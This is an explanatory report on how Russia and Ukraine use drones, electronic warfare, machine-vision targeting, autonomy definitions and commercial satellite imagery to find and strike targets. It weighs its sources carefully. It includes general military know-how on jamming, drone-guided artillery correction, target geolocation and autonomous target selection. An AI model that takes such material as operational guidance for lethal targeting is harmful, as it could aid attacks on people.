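# Drones, Satellite Intelligence and AI-Enabled Targeting in the Ukraine War

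## What are the steps from finding a target to hitting it?

Russia and Ukraine now find and attack many of their targets with small, cheap drones. Soldiers and analysts call the steps behind each attack the kill chain: detecting a target, identifying it, deciding whether to strike, attacking, and checking the result. People once did nearly all of this work, but software now does parts of it, from sorting drone video to steering a drone through its last seconds of flight.

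### From artillery spotting to machine vision

*Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French Institute of International Relations, traces the front-line drone through eight phases. In spring 2022, Ukrainian soldiers flew Mavics, consumer camera drones made by the Chinese firm DJI, and could spot Russian columns 8 to 10 km away. Soldiers used them mostly for observation and relied on artillery for most of the destruction. Russia then deployed truck-mounted jammers, which Ukrainian crews countered with signal amplifiers and remote antennas.

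Small first-person-view (FPV) drones arrived early in 2023. The pilot of an FPV drone sees through its camera and usually flies the drone straight into the target. Jammers shrank during that year from multi-ton trucks to devices of 1 to 30 kg. Drones that trail a fibre-optic cable began to spread in 2024. The cable carries the pilot's commands and the camera picture, so there is no radio link to jam, but it also makes the drone heavier, slower and harder to fly.

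Machine vision, software that finds, classifies or follows objects in camera images, spread last. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, as the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, reported in March 2025 in *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. That was about half a percent of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine built that year. By September 2026, both armies were using drones that recognise targets, navigate and guide themselves with AI, although a battlefield of fully autonomous drones had not arrived, according to McAuliffe's *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026). The Strategist's *The autonomous arms race in the Russia–Ukraine war* (2026) reports that Ukraine now masses drones along the front, sends AI-enabled mid-range drones against supply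 lines behind it and strikes deep inside Russia with long-range ones.

Estimates of the share of casualties caused by drones have risen just as steeply. Kostiuk and colleagues, citing an interview with a Ukrainian platoon commander, put it at under 10 percent in 2022 and above 70 percent in 2025. In *Ukraine's Drone War*, a mid-2026 report for the Hudson Institute, Kasapoğlu estimates that drones caused 70 to 80 percent of both armies' killed and wounded in 2025. Nobody has published a count, but the increase is hard to doubt because both armies have changed how they move. Soldiers go forward in twos and threes, and Kasapoğlu describes a de facto no-man's-land, full of drones, that reaches roughly six miles to either side of the front line.

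### Electronic warfare

Electronic warfare means jamming or faking radio and satellite-navigation signals to cut off or mislead a drone. An ordinary FPV drone depends on two radio links, one for the pilot's commands and one for the camera picture. Longer-range drones usually also need satellite navigation, such as GPS, to find their position. A jammer transmits powerful noise on the same frequencies so the receiver cannot pick out the real signal. Spoofing supplies false navigation signals that send the drone to the wrong place. Electronic warfare crews also listen to the enemy's transmissions, partly to learn which frequencies to jam.

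According to CSIS, Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cover a radius of roughly 200 to 300 m, and use larger equipment to jam far wider areas. The portable jammers disrupt a drone on its final approach, when it has dropped low and hills and buildings may already block its signal. Ukrainian jamming also brings down Ukrainian drones, a frequent problem according to Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, who commanded Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces at the time of the CSIS study.

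Guided artillery is also affected. Kostiuk and colleagues report that the accuracy of Excalibur, a satellite-guided shell, fell from 70 percent to 6 percent at the height of Ukraine's 2023 offensive, based on an interview with experts at the Ukrainian non-profit Dignitas. They do not say how close a shell had to land to count as accurate.

Jamming explains much of the push to put software on the drone itself. A computer on board needs no radio link to keep working.

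### One target through the kill chain

This section uses the invented example of a Russian howitzer under trees some way behind the front, but CSIS found Ukrainian forces using each of the systems below.

Detection may begin with a radio intercept. Griselda, a Ukrainian data-analysis system, transcribes intercepted Russian conversations, picks out places and equipment, and sends the result to DELTA, Ukraine's shared digital battlefield map. A nearby drone crew sees the new mark and sends a drone to check the location. The crew might use the German firm Quantum Systems' Vector, a surveillance drone with day and night cameras.

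The video goes to VEZHA, a streaming system inside DELTA. Software ranks the streams by how much is happening in them, so that analysts do not have to watch empty fields. Several people can watch one stream and log what they find, and each entry appears on the map with a screenshot. In early 2025 people still did most of the classifying and logging.

Then somebody has to identify the object. Both armies put out inflatable tanks and fake guns and camouflage the real ones. A heat-sensing camera can help by showing whether a vehicle has run recently. A recognition model can label the shape "artillery", but the label alone is not enough to tell whether the gun works or whose it is.

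A commander then decides whether to attack and which weapon to use: artillery, a bomber drone that drops its load and returns, or an FPV drone. CSIS found that humans still firmly control this decision.

Suppose the choice is an FPV drone with VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian guidance system. The pilot enters a PIN code to unlock the targeting function, which makes a captured drone less useful to the enemy. During the flight, the screen shows the strength and quality of the radio signal. If jamming starts, the pilot can switch on a cruise control that holds height, speed and direction until the drone has crossed the jammed area. Once the howitzer is in view, the pilot confirms it and locks on, and the software steers the final descent. The pilot can still adjust the aim if the radio link still works.

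The surveillance drone, if it is still overhead, films the result. The crew logs a destroyed gun, or the chain starts again.

The order of the steps depends on the weapon. In a 2024 demonstration that the American company Shield AI described to CSIS, Ukrainian forces launched its V-BAT surveillance drone about 40 km behind the front and flew it another 95 km into contested territory, where it located a battery of Buk air-defence missiles. The drone relayed the coordinates, and a HIMARS rocket launcher struck the battery. A rocket aimed at coordinates needs no pilot or image lock, but the target must stay where the drone last located it.

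The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* puts the change in the time from sensor to shooter at "days to minutes", and Kostiuk and colleagues use the same phrase for the effect of DELTA and similar software. This is a loose measure, because timing might start at the radio intercept, the first clear picture or the commander's order, and each would give a very different figure. The Cipher Brief's firmer point is that as targets arrive faster and in greater numbers, the limit becomes how much a person can take in and authorise in time.

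### Four functions behind the phrase "AI drone"

Much confusion about this war comes from using one name for software that does quite different jobs.

Image analysis finds and labels objects in pictures and marks them on a screen or a map. It can run on a server far from the front, as VEZHA does, and does not by itself steer drones or weapons.

Ukraine's long-range drones can find their position without GPS by comparing the camera's view with satellite and terrain data stored on board, along routes that usually have more than 1,000 waypoints. A drone that navigates by itself may still have a person controlling the attack. The Lyutyi, a Ukrainian drone that has struck oil refineries deep in Russia, could fly parts of its route by itself, but CSIS found that operators mostly controlled the final approach manually. On an FPV drone with VGI-9, by contrast, a pilot flies the drone toward the target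 and software guides the final approach.

Terminal guidance, also called last-mile guidance, steers the drone to a target that a human has already chosen during the last part of an attack. In a module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, the pilot flips one switch, then one algorithm follows the target in the picture while another flies the drone. Kostiuk and colleagues point out that basic versions follow a patch of contrast without recognising the object and require no training, while more advanced ones use trained models to tell one type of object from another.

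With autonomous target selection, the weapon picks what it strikes without human approval. This is a small technical step for a drone that already has recognition and guidance on board. The Ukrainian developer ZIR sells a module that detects vehicles and people and locks on from about 1 km. ZIR is also working towards a drone that searches an assigned zone and attacks what it finds there.

### In, on and out of the loop

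A weapon with a human in the loop needs a person to approve each attack. A weapon with a human on the loop can choose and attack targets by itself while a person supervises and can intervene. The Congressional Research Service uses "human out of the loop" as another name for full autonomy.

Writers do not always follow these definitions. CSIS describes a drone that has locked on and lost its signal as proceeding without a human in the loop, although a person chose its target moments before. A person may have approved an attack but be unable to call it off once the drone is under terminal guidance.

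Public debate about the most autonomous weapons often uses the definition in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a policy that governs the American military and binds neither army in this war. It defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version said "a human operator"; Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) notes that "human" was dropped but treats the old definition as preserved. The full definition, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), includes weapons that a supervisor can override. Weapons with ordinary terminal guidance count as semi-autonomous, meaning they may attack only individual targets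 or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

These categories depend on the operator's role and hardly at all on the machine's sophistication, according to the Congressional Research Service. Even Israel's Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that finds and destroys radar transmitters, arguably qualifies as autonomous, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026. The American Altius drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but its maker's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target, which makes it semi-autonomous when used that way. Wreckage would show what such a drone could do, but not necessarily whether an operator had made the final decision.

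The phrase "specific target groups" also leaves a gap. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a commander who sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks. If the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives, the directive does not settle whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. The American definition quoted here dates from January 2023 and is under review. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update, due by early September according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary to ask how the department would limit the risks of a rapid revision.

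CSIS found in March 2025 that Ukraine had no definition of "autonomy" or "autonomous weapons system" in law or policy. Kostiuk and colleagues wrote much the same in February 2026, but they cite CSIS for it, so their paper is weak evidence that this was still true. CSIS also found that the Ukrainian military uses "autonomous" and "unmanned" interchangeably, so a Ukrainian announcement of an autonomous drone may refer to any of the four functions, or to none.

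### How a model learns to recognise a tank

An image-recognition model is a program that uses a very large set of adjustable numbers to turn the pixels of a picture into a label. To train it, people first draw a box around each vehicle in thousands of images and write down what it is. The training program then runs an image through the model, compares the output with the human label and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this until most of the model's labels are correct.

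A model learns patterns from its training images, so it can become less useful when the scene changes. Avengers, a team that began as volunteers and now works inside the DELTA project, trained its first models in 2022 on footage from fixed roadside cameras. After the Russians withdrew from northern Ukraine, the footage came from drones instead. The angles, resolutions and object sizes were all different, and the old models became much less useful. Avengers now tests its models on images that are not in the training data, because a model could do well on its training images by memorising them. For a given tank, the test images include other colours, camouflage, bushes and anti-drone nets.

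Such a model's recall is the share of real targets that it detects, and its precision is the share of its detections that are real targets. Suppose an area contains 100 vehicles and the model marks 90 objects, of which 72 are vehicles and 18 are sheds, wrecks or decoys. Its recall is 72 percent (72 of 100) and its precision is 80 percent (72 of 90). Raising one usually lowers the other. Most models give each detection a score, and an operator who accepts only high scores gets fewer false alarms but misses more vehicles.

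A single accuracy figure may not show how often a system's alarms are right. Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that listens for incoming drones and missiles, has a false-positive rate of 1.6 percent, according to CSIS. That could mean that 1.6 percent of its alarms are false, but the term often means the share of harmless sounds that set off an alarm. In that case, if the microphones picked up 10,000 sounds, 10 of them drones and the rest harmless, and the software caught all 10 drones, it would also raise about 160 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 17 would be for a drone.

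## How do surveillance drones find and track targets?

Most surveillance drones in this war are small quadcopters or fixed-wing aircraft. A quadcopter can hover over one stretch of ground and send back live video. A fixed-wing drone has to keep moving, but it flies much farther and stays up for hours.

### The drones on both sides

Close to the front line, crews mostly fly the Mavic 3 and a similar Chinese quadcopter, the Autel Evo. By 2025 a Mavic with signal amplifiers could reach 10 to 15 km, according to Kostiuk and colleagues. Its battery lasts less than an hour, so watching one road all day takes several drones flying in turn. Crews use both daylight and thermal cameras, because a warm engine or a soldier stands out against cold ground at night.

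For longer flights, Ukraine has the Furia, the Leleka-100 and the Vector from the howitzer example. Russia's main types are the Orlan-10, the Zala and the Supercam. *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike* (Kaushal and Cranny-Evans, 2026), a study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), lists a range of more than 75 km and a flight time of four hours for the Z-16, a Zala model. The Orlan-10 may fly farther and for longer. WarDataLab's *Orlan-10*, an unsigned data page, lists 120 km and 16 hours.

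*The sky full of drones*, an older Ukrainian overview, reports that Russian surveillance drones usually fly at 2.5 to 3 km, beyond the reach of machine guns, though they may drop to 800 m on cloudy days. The Zala and the Supercam stream live video, so their crews can direct fire. Some other types follow a preset course in radio silence, so jamming hardly affects them, but their crews see the photographs only after the drone lands, when the target may have left.

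Russian commanders assign drones by distance from the front line. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia's Drone Line Experiment* (2026) describes how one Russian army did this near Kupyansk in summer 2025. At least 100 crews, with FPV drones, bombers and interceptors, covered the first 5 km beyond the Ukrainian front line. Up to 60 crews operated as far as 25 km, where Orlan-10s, Zalas and Supercams found targets for attack drones. Only eight crews covered the area from 25 to 35 km.

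### Knowing where to look

A camera zoomed in far enough to identify a gun sees very little ground at once, so crews need clues about where to point it. Many of these clues come from radio signals. Watling (2025), in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, a RUSI paper based on visits to Ukrainian units, calls electronic intelligence the most reliable passive means (one that transmits nothing) of tracking enemy positions and drones. Before an attack, Ukrainian staffs use intercepted signals and records of past Russian gunfire to narrow the search, then send drones to turn rough locations into exact ones. They also intercept video from Russian drones, which shows what the Russians are looking at.

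Russia uses radio in the same way to find Ukrainian drone crews. Its Rubicon centre, an elite drone organisation founded in August 2024, searches for the crews' high-power antennas, and Kaushal and Cranny-Evans think this is probably essential to finding crews under camouflage. Each Rubicon detachment has two radio-reconnaissance teams and two radar teams, according to FPRI's *Inside Rubicon* (2026). Russian drones also look for the muzzle flashes of Ukrainian guns. Russia previously relied more on large radars that track shells back to their source.

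Sound can also reveal targets. The Ukrainian listening network Zvook helps air-defence crews find aircraft, though it does not find howitzers. Its microphones sit in front of curved mirrors half a metre across that concentrate the sound, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Develops Acoustic Detector for FPV Drones*. The software can estimate a missile's speed and direction by comparing several sensors, as AlgorithmWatch's *From cloning actors' voices to detecting missiles* explains. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Develops FENEK Acoustic Drone Detection System* gives a detection range of up to 5 km for a drone and 7 km for a cruise missile.

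Other microphones are used to locate guns. The sound of a shot reaches each microphone at a slightly different moment, and software calculates the gun's position from those differences. NSATU's *Acoustic Sensor Systems for Artillery and Drone Threat Detection in Ukraine* (2026), a paper from NATO's assistance mission for Ukraine, gives a range of up to 25 km. Sound takes about 73 seconds to travel that far, so the gun crew has more than a minute to get away before a surveillance drone can turn towards it. The 25 km figure also needs better support, because the paper, which was drafted with the help of AI, conflates gun-locating equipment with drone-detection networks.

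Soldiers supply many of the other clues. Ukrainian units log each assault group, vehicle or scouting party they see and share the sightings with other units in near real time, according to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) in Washington. One report of movement in a tree line may mean little. Watling found that when detections accumulate at the same spot, Ukrainian staffs use the pattern to search for command posts, ammunition stores and fighting positions.

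### Orthophotos

An ordinary aerial photograph distorts the ground because the camera tilts and because hills and tall objects appear to lean away from the centre. To make an orthophoto, a drone takes many overlapping pictures, and software joins them and removes the distortion. An orthophoto has the same scale throughout, and every point on it has map coordinates.

The Ukrainian military added more than 1,700 orthophotos to DELTA in July 2026, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *See more, plan more precisely*. The ministry does not give the area they cover, so it is unclear how much of the front the crews photographed. Orthophotos cover far less ground than satellite images but add detail that is hard to make out from space.

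Two orthophotos of the same field share coordinates, so an analyst can overlay them and look for differences. Fresh wheel tracks that end at a tree line, newly turned earth or a new patch of foliage may reveal a hidden gun. DELTA notifies users when new imagery arrives for an area they have selected. Comparing images suits things that stay in place for days, such as dugouts and supply routes, but crews still need live video for a vehicle that stops for ten minutes.

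### Turning a picture into coordinates

Once a crew sees the howitzer, it has to work out where the gun is. The software starts from the drone's position and height and the direction of the camera. On flat ground, the horizontal distance to the target is the drone's height divided by the tangent of the camera's angle below the horizon. From 1,000 m up, a camera angled down at 45 degrees points at a spot 1,000 m ahead. At 20 degrees, the spot is about 2,750 m ahead, and an error of one degree moves the calculated position by about 150 m, compared with 35 m at 45 degrees.

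Any error in the drone's own position carries over into the target's coordinates, which is why jammed satellite navigation does so much harm. Without GPS, a drone can estimate its position from its last known location, speed and heading, but wind pushes it off course. If the software misjudges the wind by 2 m per second, the estimate is off by 1.2 km after ten minutes. Spoofing can be worse because the drone reports a false position as if it were correct.

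Ukrainian pilots therefore often navigate by eye. In a Business Insider article reposted by Low (2025), they describe steering by intersections and "weird-looking buildings", because eastern Ukraine is flat and its fields and tree lines look much alike. A crew can also match a bend in the road or the corner of a wood in its video to the same feature on an orthophoto, then read off the coordinates without GPS.

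### Directing the attack

An attack drone's pilot only has to get close enough to see a target such as a howitzer. An unguided shell has no camera, so a surveillance drone's crew has to correct the gunners' aim. If the crew sees a shell burst 80 m short of the target and 30 m to the left, it reports the miss, and the gunners adjust and fire again. The drone's camera shows both the target and the burst, so the correction works even if the original coordinates were poor.

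Watling reports that Ukrainian planners generally allow 8 to 10 artillery rounds to destroy a target that shell fragments can damage. Guns rarely fire more than ten rounds before enemy drones start watching them. Early in the war, the time between detection and shelling varied widely. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans cite a Ukrainian battery that was still setting up when Russian drone-directed fire hit it in 2022, but other Ukrainian soldiers remembered a delay of almost three hours.

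A drone can also mark the target with a laser. Russia's Orlan-30 does this for Krasnopol, an artillery shell that homes in on the reflected light. The shell does not need satellite navigation, but the drone must keep the target in view, and low cloud can interfere. Krasnopol's 25 km range was also a problem in 2023, because Ukrainian fire kept Russian guns well back from the front. Ukrainian forces value their own laser-guided shells against dug-in drone crews and other protected targets, because most drones cannot carry enough explosive to destroy such targets reliably.

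Russia addressed the range problem with the Lancet, a loitering munition, which is an attack drone that can circle while its crew looks for a target. Early versions reached 40 km but could stay up for only 40 minutes. Crews typically paired the Lancet with a Z-16 surveillance drone, which found the target, kept it in view and relayed the Lancet's radio signal. The Z-16 operator then watched the strike and ordered another if it failed. Rubicon's Supercam and Zala teams each have seven people, including pilots for both the surveillance drone and the loitering munition, so one unit does not have to pass a target to another.

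Kaushal and Cranny-Evans found that by 2024 Russian crews typically shelled a position first, then sent Lancets one after another until one hit. If that failed, they might bring in an Orlan-30 and Krasnopol. LostArmour, a pro-Russian website, documented just over 1,800 Lancet strikes in 2024, about 1,300 of them against artillery. Many of the guns may have survived.

Drone video often doesn't show whether a strike destroyed its target. A flash and smoke prove a hit, but a howitzer with a damaged barrel or wheel can return to service after repair in a workshop. Watling reviewed Ukrainian intelligence assessments in June 2025 and found that analysts put the number of Russian guns destroyed in drone strikes at about half of what Ukraine publicly claimed. A second flight or a later orthophoto can show whether the gun is still there, but if it is gone, a recovery crew may have taken it away for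 repair.

### Moving under observation

*Ukraine's Intermediate Range Strike Campaign* (2026), from the Institute for the Study of War in Washington, describes a "kill zone" that reaches 15 to 25 km from the front line, where drones threaten anyone who moves. Supply runs have become as dangerous as attacks. The Star's *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026) reports that rotating troops and evacuating the wounded are increasingly deadly.

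Russian infantry have adapted by infiltrating in groups of two to five. Watling describes soldiers who hold thermal sheeting away from their bodies on handles, so that it hides their heat without warming up. Each has a radio around the neck and a torch between the legs to light the ground. A Russian drone follows them, and the command post uses its video to guide them to their hiding place. Both armies have also started using motorcycles, a change RUSI links to the vulnerability of armoured vehicles to drones.

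Artillery crews now spread out and hide. Ukrainian crews operate guns singly, from pits in tree lines behind mesh screens, and check for drones before they fire. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans describe sheltering a gun in "cold" hides between missions and firing it from several "hot" hides, so that its next position is harder to predict. Meduza's *Panic in the rear* (2026) reports that drones have driven artillery and other heavy equipment back on both sides and made mechanised assaults nearly impossible.

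According to Watling, Ukrainian surveillance detected only 23 Russian tanks within 70 km of the front between 1 and 24 August 2025, compared with 470 on the southern part of the front alone in May 2023. Drones are one possible reason for the drop. Another is that Russia can choose when to risk its tanks, and it has since used more of them in deliberate attacks.

Observation still has gaps, because bad weather and drone losses can leave a sector unwatched for a while. Russian groups wait for such moments to advance. As a result, according to ISW, the front has no continuous line, Russian and Ukrainian positions are mixed together, and large-scale manoeuvre is extremely difficult but not impossible. Even when drones find targets, forces cannot always attack them, and Watling watched Ukrainian drone operators who could see far more targets than they could hit.

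### Hunting the surveillance drones

In the first months of the invasion, electronic warfare was the main danger to surveillance drones. Watling reported in The Spectator that Ukraine lost 90 percent of the drones it flew before July 2022, and that a quadcopter lasted three flights on average. Interceptors have since become a second danger. These are small, fast drones that a pilot flies into another drone, or close enough to destroy it. Ukraine began using them at scale in 2024, according to Gwara Media's *Interceptor drones destroyed over 1500 Russian drones launched to attack Ukraine* (2026).

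Official totals are large but hard to interpret. Euromaidan Press' *From 27,711 to 40,438 in two months* (2026) reports that Ukraine's Defence Ministry counted 40,438 Russian fixed-wing drones destroyed in July 2026, without separating surveillance drones from attack drones. Unmanned Airspace's *Ukrainian interceptors downed more than 33,000 Russian drones in March* gives the ministry's March total as twice February's, which implies about 16,500 for February, but Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, put the February total for interceptors at just over 1,500.

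The two counts probably cover different drones. Syrskyi counted drones "launched to attack Ukraine". He credited the Unmanned Systems Forces with downing almost 950 drones in April, of which 670 were long-range Shahed-type attack drones, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's "small" air defence downs over 2,100 Russian assets in one month* (2026). The ministry's totals also include smaller aircraft such as the Zala, Orlan and Molniya. Neither count shows how many surveillance drones Russia is losing.

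Changes in how Russia flies its drones are better evidence. A Ukrainian interceptor commander in Euromaidan Press' *Russia's strike drones now fly with escorts* says that Russian surveillance drones now rarely cross the front the way they once did. Orlan-10s often dash briefly across it or pass over too high for interceptors to reach. The commander has an interest in saying so, but Russia's choice of aircraft supports the account. RBC-Ukraine reports that cheap Molniya drones are replacing models that cost tens of thousands of dollars each. According to Ukrinform's *DIU*, the Molniya began as an attack drone, and the surveillance version carries a stabilised camera with 10x zoom.

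Russia hunts Ukrainian drones too. A video that Rubicon posted in November 2025 appears to show an interceptor closing on a Mavic, and the Kyiv Independent's *Deadly, elite, and scaling* concluded that Ukraine had in effect lost its lead in drone warfare. Rubicon also targets the crews, who are harder to replace than their aircraft. Watling found that a surveillance team's equipment can weigh 1.5 tonnes, so the team cannot move quickly once the Russians have located it. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans cite a Radio Free Europe report that Rubicon destroyed 70 percent of the drone units in one Ukrainian brigade. Crews that survive often have to work farther from the front, which reduces how far their drones can see into the Russian side by the same distance.

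## What do satellites add, and how quickly do their images reach the front?

Satellites can photograph places that few surveillance drones reach, such as airfields, ports and fuel depots deep inside Russia. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says the satellite data in DELTA cover Russian territory and all of Ukraine, including Crimea and the other occupied areas. Ukraine owned no satellites when Russia invaded, so its forces get these images from foreign companies and allied governments.

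Until recently, few satellite images reached front-line soldiers in time to be useful. Censor.NET's *Ukraine is able to locate and destroy targets more quickly in war*, a summary of a New York Times report from August 2026, describes the images as having been scarce and available only to senior commanders. In 2025, an image could take several days to reach the front. By mid-2026, some front-line units were ordering images themselves.

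### Optical and radar images

An optical satellite is a telescope with a digital sensor that records sunlight reflected from the ground. Its images look like ordinary aerial photographs, so soldiers can read them with little training. But it needs daylight and a clear sky, and NDTV notes that thick cloud covers much of the region for most of the winter.

A synthetic aperture radar (SAR) satellite sends out radar pulses and records the echoes, so it works at night and through cloud. The time an echo takes to return gives the distance to whatever reflected it. The satellite's antenna is too small to produce a sharp image from one position, so it collects echoes from the same patch of ground at many points along its path. A computer then combines them as if one enormous antenna, the "synthetic aperture", had received them all.

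The resulting image shows how strongly each spot reflects radar. Metal objects with many corners, such as vehicles and ships, send much of the pulse back and look bright. Calm water and smooth tarmac reflect the pulse away from the satellite and look dark. This contrast makes ships in a harbour and aircraft on a runway easy to see, but the image has no colour and shapes can be distorted, so only a trained analyst can tell one type of vehicle from another. Fewer satellites collect SAR images than optical ones, according to Dickey and Gleason's *Space and War in Ukraine* (2024).

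Some satellites detect radio signals instead of making images. The American company HawkEye 360 has 30 satellites that locate radio transmitters and can return to most places about once an hour, according to Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space* (June 2026). In March 2022 the company announced that it had found extensive GPS interference over Ukraine. Once such a satellite has located a transmitter, an image can help show what is around it.

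### Resolution, revisit and latency

Resolution is roughly the width of ground that one pixel covers. Vantor, the American company formerly called Maxar Intelligence, takes images at a resolution of 30 to 40 cm, according to Defense One's *‘Hybrid constellations’ are making it hard for militaries to hide* (2026). At 30 cm, a tank 7 m long and 3.5 m wide fills about 270 pixels, which is usually enough to tell it from a lorry. A standing soldier seen from above and a small bush each fill only two or three pixels, so they are hard to tell apart.

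Revisit is how often a satellite system can image the same place. Planet Labs, another American company, has about 200 satellites that together photograph much of the Earth every day. Vantor's 10 satellites cannot cover as much ground, but they can return to a high-priority spot up to 15 times a day.

Vantor's satellites photograph about 7 million square km a day worldwide, about half of it at 30 cm resolution by the company's own figures. A company executive told The New York Times that this total, more than ten times the area of Ukraine, was enough to scan the battlefield several times, but each satellite passes over Ukraine for only a few minutes at a time.

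SpaceNews' *Earth observation operators push to deliver satellite images within minutes* defines latency as the time between taking an image and delivering it. This excludes the wait for a satellite to arrive, so a soldier may receive an image 15 minutes after it was taken but two hours after requesting it.

A drone crew needs accurate coordinates as well as a picture. Vantor gives its accuracy as better than 5 m "CE90", meaning that at least 90 percent of points should lie within 5 m of their true position. Soldiers can read coordinates straight from the image, without relying on the position of a surveillance drone whose satellite navigation may be jammed.

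### From request to tablet

A soldier marks an area in a tablet app, and the satellite operator assigns the job to a satellite that will pass within view of the area. The satellite takes the image and transmits the raw data when it can reach an antenna on the ground. If the operator has few antennas, the wait to transmit alone may last hours.

Traditionally, according to Vantor's *Real-time Geospatial Intelligence* (2026), the data then travelled to a central processing site, often hundreds or thousands of miles away, which could take 15 to 30 minutes. There they waited in a queue with every other image from the company's satellites. Software then turned the raw data into a finished image and sent it to a server for the customer to download. Customers without their own ground station typically waited 90 minutes or more.

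Vantor cut most of this delay on the ground. It now processes data close to the antenna that receives them, and urgent images no longer wait behind routine ones. It also chooses the antenna for each job, because moving the receiving site by 500 miles can change the delivery time by more than 20 minutes. In early tests in several regions, images consistently arrived within 15 minutes, and the fastest took 11. These are the company's own results, but Vantor also gave a live demonstration in California, reported in April 2026. An image with 30 cm resolution appeared on its website after 13 minutes.

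Vantor notes that some providers measure delivery time only until an image arrives at the storage server, even though a slow connection can add a lot of time before the user receives it. Front-line units often have little bandwidth. In SpaceNews' *Ukrainian forces test direct-to-device satellite imagery for frontline troops*, published in May 2026, Vantor executive Susanne Hake says the company has to limit the area or size of large files, such as 3D images, before it can send them to a soldier's device.

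### The 2026 trials

Small Ukrainian teams began testing direct delivery around the end of 2025. Vantor supplied the images, working with Persistent Systems, an American communications firm; Bravo1Alpha, a Dutch geospatial intelligence company; and Burevii, a Ukrainian defence manufacturer. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Shortens Kill Chain by 90 Percent Using Direct-to-Soldier Satellite Images*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report from June 2026, says that images reached phones, tablets and laptops in as little as 15 minutes.

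The teams could order an image, share it with units hundreds of kilometres away, attack, and order another image to check the damage. The companies and people involved in the missions told the Journal that the system had cut the time to find and hit a target by up to 90 percent. They had an interest in its success, and the percentage has no stated baseline. The figure also applies to particular test scenarios, according to 24 Канал's *Супутникова розвідка за 15 хвилин* (2026), a Ukrainian explainer.

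Still, a large reduction is plausible. Hake said targeting cycles had fallen from days to hours, and a 90 percent cut would reduce two days to about five hours.

Faster image delivery can explain only a small part of such a saving. Cutting latency from 90 minutes to 15 saves 75 minutes, less than 3 percent of two days. The bigger change was that images no longer went through a central review in Kyiv, which could take hours or days. A Ukrainian fighter said reports from human sources needed at least two days of review.

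Former intelligence officials warned the Journal that skipping the review would make soldiers more likely to act on wrong information. The New York Times found that troops still needed a more experienced commander's approval to strike, although the process had become much simpler. That approval is a check, but the commander may not have a specialist's analysis of the image.

The Times also reports that images could arrive in as little as 15 minutes but usually took up to a few hours. This is probably a better guide to everyday use than the trial results, and it is still much faster than the days soldiers had waited before.

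In November 2026, Lenta.ru's *Получение Украиной от США спутниковых снимков целей в России сократили до семи минут* (2026), a Russian summary of a SpaceNews report, said that Vantor could deliver an image to Ukraine even faster, in seven minutes. Matt Jenkins, the company's chief engineer for space systems, had given the figure at a conference in California.

The seven minutes are measured from the soldier's request, while the 15 minutes are measured from when the satellite takes the image. Seven-minute delivery is possible only if a satellite is already in a suitable position when the soldier asks. Lenta.ru presents it as an existing service, but NEWSru.co.il's *Украина сможет получать спутниковые снимки ситуации на фронте вдвое быстрее* (2026) describes it as a demonstration that lacked full independent verification. This best case is a poor guide to how long a unit would wait on an ordinary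 day.

### The meeting place under the trees

In one case from the trials, a Ukrainian unit in the south-east detected electronic signals from a building surrounded by trees. It sent a surveillance drone, but spring leaves hid most of the site. Satellite images then showed armoured vehicles parked there, according to Khomenko in *Ukraine Sends Satellite Intelligence Straight to Soldiers’ Phones, Bypassing HQ*. After watching for several days, the unit concluded that Russian officers were planning operations in the building, and attacked it with a drone.

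The published accounts do not explain why the satellites saw more than the drone. Vantor's satellites use optical cameras, which cannot see through leaves. Repeated satellite images from different angles may have shown the vehicles through gaps in the trees, or the drone may have had to stay too far away to look straight down. The account of the strike comes from the unit itself.

The unit watched the site for days, so fast delivery was not essential. It needed the radio signals to know where to look and repeated images to work out what the building was for.

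Old images were just as useful in a spring mission called Starfall II. Ukraine's Brigade 422, which carries out mid-range strikes, compared a new image of a former agricultural site with pictures from before the invasion. The buildings had changed, and there were fresh tyre tracks like those of military vehicles. The brigade concluded that the site was an ammunition depot and destroyed it with attack drones. Commanders can also search commercial companies' large archives of such images for felled trees or newly cleared ground.

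### The People's Satellite

In 2022 Ukraine's Serhiy Prytula Charity Foundation used public donations to buy access to a satellite operated by the Finnish company ICEYE. The deal also gave Ukraine images from the company's other SAR satellites. The project, which Ukrainians call the "People's Satellite", is the country's best-known source of radar images.

Ukraine's military intelligence agency announced on 27 May 2026 that the project had supplied more than 5,900 radar images since September 2022. UNITED24 Media's *How a Crowdfunded Ukrainian Satellite Became a Nightmare for Russia’s War Machine* reports that the agency used the images to find air-defence systems, aircraft, fuel depots and ships, and to check the results of strikes. The agency has released images of the Olenya air base, ships near Novorossiysk and equipment hidden in a belt of trees.

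The total averages a little over four images a day for the whole war zone and the Russian territory behind it. ICEYE's co-founder, Rafał Modrzewski, has said that the company's satellites can image a single target 20 to 24 times a day. He was describing what the fleet could do if it concentrated on one place, so both figures can be right. Ukraine may also receive ICEYE images outside the project, but the project's total suggests analysts had to choose their targets carefully.

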